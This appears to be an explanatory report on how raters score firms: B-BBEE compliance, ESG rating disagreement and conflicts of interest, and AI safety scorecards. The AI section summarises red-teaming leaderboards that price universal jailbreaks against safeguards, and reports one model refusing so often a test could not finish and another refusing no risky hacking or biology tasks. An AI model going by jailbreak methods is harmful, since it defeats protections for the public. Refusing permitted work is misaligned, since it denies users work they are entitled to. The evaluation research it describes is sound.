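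Tax records offer firmer evidence that South African firms respond to thresholds. *How do small firms respond to tax schedule discontinuities?* used records of all firms and found that many reported incomes at the points where the small-business tax rate goes up. The clusters were sharp and moved as soon as the government moved the thresholds. Firms rarely change their actual operations that fast, so much of the response was probably a change in what they reported, including understated sales and legal tax planning.

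Firms may have a stronger incentive to stay below a B-BBEE limit than below a tax threshold. A firm that crosses a tax threshold pays the higher rate only on the income above it, but one that crosses R10 million can lose its automatic level. Researchers could use the same tax records to look for clusters of firms just below the B-BBEE limits. The small-enterprise category ran from R5 million to R35 million under the 2007 codes, and the revised codes raised these limits to R10 million and R50 million. If firms respond to the limits, the clusters should have moved with them, and the cluster just below R10 million should consist mostly of firms without majority black ownership.

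### Whether B-BBEE works

The Commission launched its ten-year study in July 2026 under a theme that began "B-BBEE Is Working", according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). Polity reports that the study concluded the policy "has not failed". It also reports that 24% of large companies were non-compliant in 2023.

Relying on scores weakens this case, because they would rise under either real change or box-ticking. The Commission partly accepts this. It has called for better national data on the policy's economic outcomes, and a planning document that Steenkamp and MacKay quote says that compliance reports do not fully show the policy's impact.

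Commissioner Tshediso Matona sounded less confident in November. Sokutu (2026), in *‘We have not gone far enough on empowerment’*, reports him saying that black people have become disillusioned with the policy and regard it as "nice, but an instrument that has not reached them". He also said officials use their positions to benefit people they know. Matona was explaining the governing ANC's losses in local elections, so this was a political judgement rather than a research finding. His view is compatible with the July study, because average scores can rise while most households notice no change.

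Other defenders also concede faults. Koteli (2026), in *B-BBEE is imperfect and needs work, says BMF President*, reports that the president of the Black Management Forum, a lobby for black managers, calls the policy imperfect but defends it as a remedy for historical exclusion. Trade minister Parks Tau told a conference in November that the government's review is "how we defend transformation", and rejected American demands to drop the ownership rules.

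*South Africa's BEE Policy* (Meyer, 2026) credits B-BBEE with a larger black middle class and more diverse boardrooms, but notes that 70% of working-age households still have low incomes and that youth unemployment is 62.2%. *South Africa's transformation drive under scrutiny as JSE black ownership remains low* (Sokutu, 2026) reports that two of the biggest banks, Standard Bank and Nedbank, have less than 1% black ownership and have not done an empowerment deal for a decade.

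Critics who want a different policy stress its effect on growth. In Steenkamp and MacKay's survey, 35% of firms said the rules had reduced their employment, 4% said the rules had increased it, and 48% reported reinvesting less. These are the firms' own opinions, and nobody knows what they would have done without the rules. Among the non-compliant firms, 21% said they had chosen not to comply because they considered the policy illegitimate, and such firms may be quick to blame it.

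Steenkamp and MacKay give a more concrete example in Sasol, an energy and chemicals company with a class of shares that only black South Africans and empowerment entities may hold. These shares pay the same dividends as ordinary ones, but trade at a discount that has grown from 23% to about 57%. The black ownership is real, but a holder who sells now gets less than half the ordinary price, which makes the shares a poor way for their first owners to build capital. Steenkamp and MacKay go too far in calling this a transfer of wealth away from black South Africans, because buyers must also qualify and they get the same dividends for less than half the money.

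The two sides are partly arguing about different goals. A policy could put many more black people in charge of companies and still do little for an unemployed 20-year-old, whose prospects depend more on schools and economic growth. The scorecard can't be used to judge the policy's effect on growth, because none of its five elements measures it.

Steenkamp and MacKay complain that the Commission releases no data for others to analyse and has published no detailed research. However, Freight News' *Report publication* (2026) shows that the ten-year study came out about three weeks before their own report. SAnews reports that the trade department has promised to work with Statistics South Africa on the policy's future. If the two linked certificates to tax and wage records, researchers could see whether black employees' pay rises after a company earns its skills points, and whether small suppliers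 survive after the company's support ends.

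## Why ESG raters disagree, and when they favour their clients

Researchers have closely measured disagreement among ESG raters, each of which uses its own method, but not among South African verification agencies. Some of the disagreement among ESG raters is noise, which may help or hurt any company, and some is bias towards companies that a rater has a reason to please.

### How far six raters disagree

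*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the 2014 ESG ratings of 924 companies by six agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI. It measured agreement by correlation, which is 1 when two raters' scores move exactly together and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between two ESG raters was 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit raters.

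The last column of this table gives the chance that a company rated above average by one agency is also rated above average by the other, assuming scores follow a bell curve. If the two agencies' scores were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

| Pair of raters | Correlation | Chance of agreeing that a company is above average |
|---|---|---|
| ESG raters that agree least | 0.38 | 62% |
| Average pair of ESG raters | 0.54 | 68% |
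| ESG raters that agree most | 0.71 | 75% |
| Credit raters | 0.99 | 95% |

The raters agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.42 for social matters and 0.53 for the environment.

In the 2020 draft of *Aggregate Confusion*, only 15 companies were in the top fifth of all six rankings, although each top fifth held about 184. Another 23 were in the bottom fifth of all six. Six unrelated rankings would have produced less than one company on each list, so the raters do detect something in common. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Signal in the Noise* that noise makes up more than 60% of a score, and they consider the rest worth keeping.

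### Scope, measurement and weight

Two raters can disagree because they look at different things (scope), assess the same thing differently (measurement), or give it different importance (weight).

Suppose Rooikrans were a listed company and two invented agencies, Alder and Birch, rated it out of 100. Alder gives it 80 for pollution, 60 for labour practices and 40 for tax conduct, and averages them to get 60. The table shows the rating Birch would give if its method differed from Alder's in each of three ways separately, and then in all three at once.

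| How Birch differs | Calculation | Birch's rating | Gap from Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: it ignores tax | (80 + 60) ÷ 2 | 70 | +10 |
| Measurement: it judges labour practices by court cases instead of staff turnover, and gives 30 | (80 + 30 + 40) ÷ 3 | 50 | −10 |
| Weight: pollution counts for half, the others for a quarter each | 40 + 15 + 10 | 65 | +5 |
| All three: it ignores tax, gives labour practices 30 and counts pollution double | (2 × 80 + 30) ÷ 3 | 63 | +3 |

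The two ratings in the last row are almost the same, even though the agencies agree only about pollution. Disagreements between real raters also partly cancel out when the raters add up their scores. The average correlation between raters was 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy, both lower than for the environment as a whole.

Real raters are harder to compare than Alder and Birch because they break ESG into different pieces. Moody's ESG used 38 indicators and Refinitiv used 282. Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators from the six raters into 64 categories by what each was meant to assess. Only ten categories appeared in all six ratings, and only three raters covered taxes.

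They then used regression to find the formula that best fit each rater's ratings, and so to estimate the weight the rater gave to each category. These formulas explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in the ratings. Keeping the weights secret would therefore give a rater little protection against anyone who has its indicator data.

With these formulas, they could split the gap between any two raters into scope, measurement and weight. The scope part came from categories that only one of the two raters covered. They found the measurement part by applying the same weights to both raters' scores in the shared categories. The rest was due to weight.

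| Pair of raters | Measurement | Scope | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| KLD and MSCI | 17% | 81% | 3% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 52% | 59% | −10% |

Rounding makes some rows add up to 101%. The negative figure means that differences in weight partly offset differences in scope. KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company and probably used much of the same data, so they differed mainly in what they chose to include.

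The 2020 draft uses the mining company Barrick Gold as an example. Refinitiv rated it 0.52 standard deviations above the average company, and KLD rated it 1.10 below. Measurement accounted for 0.77 standard deviations of the gap, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. About a third of the gap came from the raters' different views of how Barrick paid its executives.

The split between measurement and scope depends on how finely one sorts the indicators. If only identical indicators counted as shared, all the disagreement would be due to scope. Sorting the indicators into 26 broad categories instead of 64 raises measurement's share to 60%. Sustainalytics had 21 indicators for supply chains and S&P Global had three, so some of what the study calls measurement is disagreement about which parts of a supply chain to examine. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement. Weight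 had a small share in every version.

The raters disagreed even about plain facts. Whether one person is both chief executive and chair of the board is a matter of public record, but the correlation between raters on that point was only 0.59. Companies that scored well on lobbying with Sustainalytics tended to score badly with Moody's ESG.

### The rater effect

A rater that gives a company a high score in one category tends to give it high scores in others too. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect, and psychologists call it the halo effect. The company and the category together explained 47% of the variation in category scores. Adding the identity of the rater, and so its general view of the company, raised this to 62%.

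They did not establish the cause. Many raters may assign analysts to companies rather than to topics, so an analyst who admires a company's climate policy also scores its labour practices. Some raters also do not give a good score for any question that a company leaves blank in their questionnaire, whatever its conduct. A company that neglects the questionnaire therefore loses points in many categories at once.

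Each of these causes would give companies an easy way to gain points. If analysts' general impressions affect scores, one well-publicised project could raise a company's scores for unrelated conduct. If blank answers lower scores, a company could gain more by hiring someone to fill in the forms than by changing the conduct they ask about. The study did not test whether companies do either.

The rater effect also makes averaging several ratings less useful, because the errors are not random. *Peer Group Matters* (2026) found that the errors do not cancel out across a whole industry either, since combining company ratings into industry ratings did not bring the raters closer together.

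### More disclosure can widen the gap

Raters often have to guess when companies don't disclose data. Berg said in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely* that if a company does not publish how many women it has in management, agencies use another figure as a proxy. More disclosure should therefore make their ratings more similar, as it does for credit ratings.

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found instead that raters disagreed more about a company when it disclosed more. They studied 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, using ratings from MSCI, Thomson Reuters and Sustainalytics on a scale of 0 to 100. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of a company's ratings in a given year, which averaged 12.3 points. When a company's disclosure score rose by 15 points out of 100, disagreement rose by about 1.4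 points, or 11%.

Companies choose how much to publish, so something else could have caused both the increase in disclosure and the increase in disagreement. The researchers therefore studied countries and stock exchanges that made ESG reporting compulsory at different times. Raters disagreed more about companies after the new rules covered them, relative to companies elsewhere. The researchers advise caution about this test because many of the affected companies came from a small number of countries.

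Their explanation is that raters with no data fall back on similar rules of thumb, such as treating silence on an important topic as a bad sign or assuming the company is average for its industry. Once the company publishes injury rates, lost working days and compensation claims, each rater has to choose a figure and decide whether it is good. When the software company Workday expanded its sustainability report from 54 pages to 98, its environmental rating went up at Thomson Reuters, down at MSCI and stayed the same at Sustainalytics.

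If that is right, some of the earlier agreement came from raters lacking the same information, and close agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are accurate. The study measured how much companies published, not whether they used the same format, so it does not contradict Berg's view that standard disclosure would help. It does suggest that longer reports alone will not help.

In the published version of the study, Christensen and colleagues also report that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. Two raters can agree that a company has a safety policy but may differ over whether its injury rate is acceptable. Raters could disagree less by counting policies and ignoring injuries, but this would make box-ticking easier. Serafeim wrote in *ESG*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that ESG measurement has mostly covered activities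 rather than outcomes.

### Raters that share owners with the companies they rate

Berg and colleagues say that rating shopping does not apply to ESG raters, because the raters are paid by investors and not by the companies they rate. But a company can still advertise its best rating, and a rater may have other reasons to please the company.

Researchers look for favouritism by testing whether a company's rating rises when the rater gains a reason to favour it. They can then check whether an unconnected rater agrees with the higher rating, and whether the company later behaves any better.

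In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao (2025) applied all these tests to KLD. They call a company a "sister firm" of KLD if the same large investor holds shares in both. A fund manager with a stake in the rater might want high ratings for the companies in its funds, because high ratings attract savers' money and so increase its fees.

KLD gave higher ratings to its sister firms, the companies that shared an owner with it, especially when that owner had a larger stake in KLD. This could simply reflect the kind of company that big investors buy, but Tang and colleagues found that KLD's rating of a company also rose after a change in KLD's ownership made the company a sister firm. Agencies without the shared owner did not rate these companies more highly. Sister firms with high initial ratings also tended to perform worse on ESG later.

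According to a summary of *The Determinants of ESG Ratings* by Mirova, an asset manager, KLD gave sister firms the extra points mostly on items with little financial importance. It did not inflate their ratings in the same way on financially important concerns. Inflating scores on minor items is less likely to embarrass a rater, because fewer investors will notice.

The higher ratings could have more innocent explanations. The common owner might tell its companies how KLD scores them, and there was modest evidence of this. It might also press them to improve, but investors' shareholder proposals were not linked to higher ratings, and real improvement would not fit the worse results later. Tang and colleagues conclude that owners' influence fits the evidence better than the alternatives, but they don't claim to have settled the matter. They studied one rater early in the industry's growth,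 so the result may not hold for others.

### When credit raters bought ESG raters

In 2019 Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought the ESG ratings business of RobecoSAM. Both buyers earn fees from companies that need credit ratings, so the purchases gave the two ESG raters a financial connection to some of the companies they were already rating.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) compares companies that were already paying clients of an ESG rater's new owner with companies that were not. Mirova reports that the two groups' ratings showed no meaningful difference in trend before the purchases, and that the inflation appeared between 2019 and 2021. If clients had simply been improving faster, the gap would probably have begun to open before the purchases. The increase was 0.214 on the study's scale for the third of clients with the closest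 credit rating relationships, and 0.108 for the third with the weakest.

Part of this increase could be innocent, because a client that answered its ESG rater's questionnaire more fully after the purchase would lose fewer points for unanswered questions. Either way, the higher ratings had commercial value. Clients whose ratings rose more also issued more green bonds, which companies sell to finance environmental projects.

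The effect was smaller for companies with more transparent ESG disclosure. Together with the work of Christensen and colleagues, this suggests that disclosure gives honest raters more to disagree about but leaves a biased rater less room to favour a client. That is a problem for anyone who judges raters by how closely they agree.

### A record that changes afterwards

A rater can also alter its past scores. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares two copies of Refinitiv's ESG data, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. The median overall score was 18% lower in the later copy, even though both covered the same companies in the same years.

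Refinitiv had introduced a new scoring method in 2020 and applied it to earlier years. This keeps a long series of scores consistent and is not in itself evidence of bad faith. But in the revised data, companies with higher ESG scores had earned better stock market returns, a link that did not appear in the original data. A provider that sells ESG scores to investors benefits if high scores seem to go with high returns.

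Revised histories also make raters harder to check. If a company scored well before a scandal but the database now shows a poor score for that year, a user may think the rater foresaw the trouble. Researchers could detect the change in this case only because someone had kept the old download. Some findings hold with either version, however. Christensen and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated their analysis with revised past scores from Thomson Reuters, whose product was later sold under the Refinitiv name.

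### Higher scores without cleaner conduct

Companies can raise their ratings without any help from the rater. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, found that when a leading ESG rater changed its model to emphasise particular criteria more, companies' reported performance on those criteria improved within the same month. The improvement was larger among companies whose investors and customers cared about ESG.

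A company can update a web page in a month far more easily than it can reform its supply chain. Cornaggia and Cornaggia found no evidence that the reported improvements predicted real changes in conduct, and describe the improvements as apparently cosmetic. Some may still have been honest, if companies were publishing true and long-standing policies for the first time.

A company can also lower its reported pollution by selling a dirty plant, though this takes longer. Suppose Rooikrans sells its metal-plating workshop, its main source of toxic waste, to a supplier and then buys the same plated parts from that supplier. Rooikrans now reports much less pollution, but the workshop produces as much waste as before.

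In *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025) examined nearly 900 sales of polluting American plants between 2000 and 2020. Companies tended to sell after coming under environmental pressure. The buyers faced less pressure, and often had a supply relationship or joint venture with the seller. Pollution at the plants did not fall after the sale, but the sellers talked more about their environmental policies in calls with investors, and their ESG ratings rose.

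Companies also sell plants for ordinary business reasons, and selling to a partner is legal. The sellers may not have lied to anyone. Their ratings rose because the raters attributed a plant's pollution to whoever owned it. More accurate measurement at each company would not fix this, because the weakness is in what the ratings cover.

Raters could also count pollution by suppliers, but the data are poor. Berg, Jay and colleagues report that Trucost, a widely used source of carbon emissions data, had to estimate about 80% of its figures for emissions from companies' own operations and the energy they buy, and about 95% of those for supply chains and other indirect sources. Estimates based on industry averages would do little to catch Rooikrans, because they would assign its supplier a typical amount of pollution.

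### The argument over one standard method

A single official method would remove much of the confusion. Investors would know what a grade meant, and a company would know which improvements would raise it. Berg and colleagues point out that conflicting ratings now weaken the incentive to improve, and that a boss whose bonus depends on one rating may "hit the target" but "miss the point". With one rating, a company also couldn't pick the most flattering one to display. A regulator could check a rater's work against the rules, as the B-BBEE Commission did when an agency reused old accounts.

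*The Economist* argued in 2022 that investors should measure only the environmental part of ESG, or even just carbon emissions.

Berg, Jay and colleagues oppose standardising the ratings, warning that it would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and raters would have no reason to improve. They also reject the carbon-only option because important things are often hard to measure and carbon figures are less reliable than they look.

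They also argue that no single set of weights can represent everyone's values. Suppose three investors rank climate, labour rights and corruption in order of importance:

| Investor | Most important | Second | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Climate | Labour rights | Corruption |
| B | Labour rights | Corruption | Climate |
| C | Corruption | Climate | Labour rights |

Two of the three put climate above labour rights, two put labour rights above corruption, and two put corruption above climate. Majority voting therefore can't rank the issues, because each one loses to another. This makes it hard to agree on weights, but governments regularly choose weights without unanimous support, as South Africa's trade minister does for B-BBEE. A stronger objection to official weights is that investors who disagree with them would still want another rating.

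Another of their objections applies to any rating that adds up points. A company that scores 60 for its treatment of women and 20 for its treatment of LGBTQ+ staff averages 40. It could keep that average by treating women worse and LGBTQ+ staff better, a trade most people would find unacceptable. Minimum scores for each item, like those in the B-BBEE codes, would limit such trades.

They want standard disclosure by companies, open methods and a common list of categories, rather than a single rating method, so that investors can see where raters differ. Raters could then compete on how well they interpret the same facts. Berg (2025) adds that ESG, unlike creditworthiness, has no single outcome to test a rating against. Investment firms helped fund some of this research. They buy ESG data and would benefit if it were better and more open, though that does not make the argument wrong.

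The evidence on divergence supports their position on one point. A common set of weights would be the easiest standard to impose, but differences in weights account for only about 6% of the disagreement. A standard method would also need to specify scope and measurement, and the more it relied on company reports, the more it would depend on standard disclosure anyway.

Having several raters also makes bias easier to find. Tang and colleagues could show that KLD was unusually generous to sister firms partly because other agencies had rated the same companies. A company that tailors its reports to one of six raters' methods may gain little from the other five, whereas with only one method the tailoring would affect every user. Having several raters helps less if users see only the rating that the company or fund manager chooses to show them.

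### EU and UK rules

The European Union's regulation on ESG ratings, which has applied since 2 July 2026, governs raters but does not prescribe their methods. Raters that serve the EU market need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) or another form of approval. There are transitional arrangements for existing raters and lighter rules at first for small ones. Raters must publish information about their methods, including whether a rating concerns financial risks to the company, the company's effect on the world, or both. ESMA can fine a rater up to 10% of its annual turnover, but may not interfere with the content of its ratings.

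A rater must also let a company point out factual errors before publishing the company's first rating. Like appeals to a verification agency, this could bias scores upwards.

The rules on conflicts of interest address some of the problems the studies found. A rater may not sell consultancy or credit ratings, but another company in the same group may. An ESG rater owned by Moody's or S&P could therefore comply while another subsidiary kept collecting credit rating fees from the same clients. ESMA can require a rater to deal with conflicts arising from its ownership, but it is unclear whether it will do so when the ties are as indirect as those between KLD and its sister firms, where an investor only holds shares in both.

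The United Kingdom is moving more slowly. Legislation made in 2025 brings ESG raters under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and they will need its authorisation from 29 June 2028. In December 2025 the FCA proposed rules on transparency, governance, conflicts of interest and complaint handling. Like the EU, it did not propose a standard method. Until the new regime starts, British raters can sign a voluntary code of conduct.

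Berg and his co-authors want regulators to pursue standard disclosure, but the EU, to reduce the burden on business, has exempted most of the companies that its sustainability reporting law was originally meant to cover. Raters will still have to estimate much of what those companies do, or rely on whatever the companies choose to publish.

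## Safety scorecards for AI companies and how far they agree

Like ESG ratings, AI safety scorecards each use their own method. But there are only about a dozen companies to rate, and no regulator authorises the raters. Non-profits and university researchers run most of the scorecards and don't charge the companies, so an AI company can't threaten to take its fee to a more lenient rater.

### How the AI Safety Index works

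One of the broadest scorecards is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute produced its fourth edition, published in July 2026, in five steps:

1. Staff selected nine companies, mainly by how their models ranked in April on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models. They also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.
2. They settled on 37 indicators in six domains. Thirty-five came from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover major safety incidents and military use.
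3. They collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026, including company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, partly about matters that companies rarely publish, such as how they protect whistleblowers.
4. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), each covering the domains they knew best. They judged companies against a fixed standard, not against each other, and decided for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved.
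5. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

The domains are risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Existential safety covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Since the domains count equally, an indicator in existential safety counts on average two and a half times as much as one in information sharing.

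### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not rated | No |

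Anthropic had the highest grade in five domains, and OpenAI led in risk assessment. Every company did badly on existential safety, where the best grade was a D+.

Small changes in letter grades mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the institute's report still gives it a C+. Assuming four experts graded each domain, a B− instead of a C from one of them in one domain would have raised OpenAI's overall score to 2.31, and its grade would not have fallen.

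DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F in a year. It scored 0.37 in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and slightly higher in 2026, with an F both times. xAI's fall is harder to dismiss. Its score nearly halved over the same year, from 1.23 to 0.65, and reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of children. But xAI also stopped answering the survey, the institute added two indicators, and one of the seven reviewers was new, so the fall doesn't measure a change in conduct alone.

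A grade can also improve while reviewers lose confidence. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C in July 2025 to B− in July 2026, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat from earlier pledges had undermined such frameworks "across the board".

### What other ratings score

The AI Safety Index combines documents, test results and some evidence of conduct, such as lawsuits and press reports. Other ratings are narrower.

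SaferAI, a French non-profit, scores only safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's 65 criteria to the frameworks of 12 companies. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and up to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with lower marks for phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and the median company 18%. These figures predate SaferAI's July 2026 update. The researchers published a reason for each of their 780 scores, which makes mistakes easy to dispute, but their account of the scoring process includes no stage for companies to reply.

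The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other American universities, scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to energy use. Companies have more chance to reply to this index than to the other scorecards, because they can submit their own reports, discuss the findings with the researchers and publish more information to earn points.

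Two ratings from the second half of 2026 use tests of AI models. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, tried to "jailbreak" four leading models, that is, to get past the safeguards that stop them from helping with dangerous requests. As *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains, FAR.AI combined known techniques into several hundred thousand test prompts and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The announcement does not mention a right of reply, but a company that disagrees could run its own attacks.

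The newest scorecard tracks how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 2 December that safety differed widely between models, with open models doing worst. Anyone can download and modify an open model, so a safety rating of the original may not describe the version that people use.

### Where the rankings agree

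This table compares the results for the nine companies in the AI Safety Index. AIGazine lists most of the transparency scores, and Alibaba's is calculated from the average for all 13 companies.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (out of 4.3) | SaferAI, 2025 frameworks | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Cost of a universal jailbreak, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 | None found below $14,000 |
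| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 | None found below $14,000 |
| Google | 2.01 | 20% | 41 | Under $300 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 | – |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 | $58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 | – |
| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 | – |

*Aggregate Confusion* studied how far ESG raters agree, but nobody seems to have published a similar study of AI safety ratings. We can do a rough check on the five companies that appear in all of the first three columns, using rank correlation, which works like ordinary correlation but compares only the order of the companies.

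| Pair of ratings | Rank correlation | Chance of agreeing at least this well if the orders were random |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 0.9 | 4% |
| AI Safety Index and Transparency Index | 0.9 | 4% |
| SaferAI and Transparency Index | 0.7 | 12% |

These correlations are higher than the average of 0.54 between ESG raters, but five companies are far too few to show that AI safety scorecards agree more closely. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.9 among five companies is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.99. The correlation between the AI Safety Index and the Transparency Index falls to 0.79 when all eight companies they share are included.

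All three ratings rank Anthropic first and xAI last of the five companies, but each ranks OpenAI, Google and Meta in a different order. A business choosing between those three companies would get little help from the ratings, although it would have good reason to examine xAI more closely.

The raters also share evidence. SaferAI supplied material for the AI Safety Index's domain on safety frameworks, and the institute took benchmark results from the Center for AI Safety and Stanford. If SaferAI misread a framework, the mistake could affect both its own ratings and the index's, making them look more consistent.

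Some of the apparent disagreement between raters may also be change over time, because the scorecards have different dates. SaferAI's figures for Anthropic rest on a framework from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Among the six companies that the Transparency Index has covered since 2023, Meta fell from first that year to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth, though the researchers had also rewritten the indicators for 2025.

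### Why the rankings differ

As with ESG ratings, differences between AI safety scorecards can come from scope, measurement or weight. There isn't enough data to estimate what percentage of the differences comes from each, but there are individual cases of all three.

DeepSeek ranks differently in the two indexes mainly because they measure different things. Of the eight companies scored by both indexes, it came fourth in the Transparency Index, just ahead of Meta, but seventh in the AI Safety Index. Companies that release open models tend to disclose more about them, which earns transparency points. DeepSeek has no safety framework, and the AI Safety Index gave it an F in that domain.

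The AI Safety Index puts Google 0.69 points ahead of Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta one percentage point ahead of Google. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope, because they don't count research and other documents that other raters do. They add that Meta's framework sets out threats in more detail, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. Scope explains much of the gap, since Google's lead shrinks to a C against a C− in the AI Safety Index's domain for safety frameworks. The Index's reviewers had SaferAI's evidence, so the rest of the gap must come from measurement, weighting or a newer version of a framework.

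Changing the weights alone could change the order of some companies in SaferAI's ranking, which gives its four dimensions 25% each. If the dimension for reducing risks counted for 35% and the other three split the rest equally, Google would move ahead of Meta. If governance counted for 19%, with the rest again split equally, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic. Weights mattered little among ESG raters, but they can matter much more for rankings when companies' scores are this close.

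Differences in how raters measure matter most when one reads documents and another runs tests. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index gave Google and OpenAI the same grades for risk assessment (C+) and for current harms (C). In FAR.AI's tests, the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were broken for less than $300, while no attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can document its testing process well and still release a model with weak safeguards. However, FAR.AI tested only resistance to misuse, so the results differ partly because the two raters cover different things.

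Z.ai, a starker example, came fifth in the AI Safety Index, with a C− for current harms. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in its tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The same rater's document analysis and tests could therefore give readers very different impressions of a company.

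Test results don't all agree either. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported in late 2025 that an Anthropic model led its safety ranking and Google's Gemini 3 Pro trailed, which fits FAR.AI's later results. But in *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) from F5, which sells security products, Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model scored 78, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored only 65 and its much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano scored 75. OpenAI's rank on such a list depends on which of its models you compare, so a single grade for a company can hide large differences between its products. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly calls the AI Safety Index more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking products.

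### Openings for gaming

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It relies on public documents because companies control what outsiders can see. For example, companies rarely reveal how much they spend protecting their models from theft, so the institute left that out and chose indicators where the evidence showed meaningful differences. This is sensible, but it favours a company that writes good documents over one that does good work quietly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent tests don't always confirm what developers report.

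Press reports sometimes reveal what a company's policies don't. Meta's written whistleblowing policy looked reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a critic from speaking out. Such evidence depends on journalists and former employees, and reviewers disagreed about what to do without it. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some said there was little to judge, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. If a lack of reports counts in a company's favour, the company can improve its score by suppressing complaints.

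Relying on documents may also be unfair to Chinese companies, which publish fewer voluntary pledges partly because the state already imposes rules on them. The institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese law to reduce this bias. It then worried that the grades of some Chinese companies mostly reflected the law rather than their own efforts.

Companies can also game the survey, because nobody audits their answers. Whether a company answers at all is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted those indicators equally, which they don't have to do, going from F to A on this one would add 0.07 to a company's overall score. xAI, which didn't answer, missed a D− by only 0.05.

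The five companies that answered the institute's survey took the top five places. They may have answered because they had more to show, or scored well partly because they answered, and the grades don't distinguish between these explanations. The institute uses the survey to fill gaps in public information, and Cumming (2025) presented companies' participation as "a win for transparency" in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. The institute also publishes the answers in full, so employees can contradict any they know to be wrong. For 2026 it added questions about companies' financial ties to their outside testers, which makes it harder to present a dependent tester as independent.

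The same link between effort and score appears in the Transparency Index. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the 2025 edition and the researchers prepared reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. The gap isn't simply a reward for paperwork, because Anthropic did well without writing a report and companies that value openness are more likely to write one. Writing a report also isn't gaming if the disclosures are true and useful, since the index is meant to measure transparency. The same disclosures would be weaker evidence in a safety rating.

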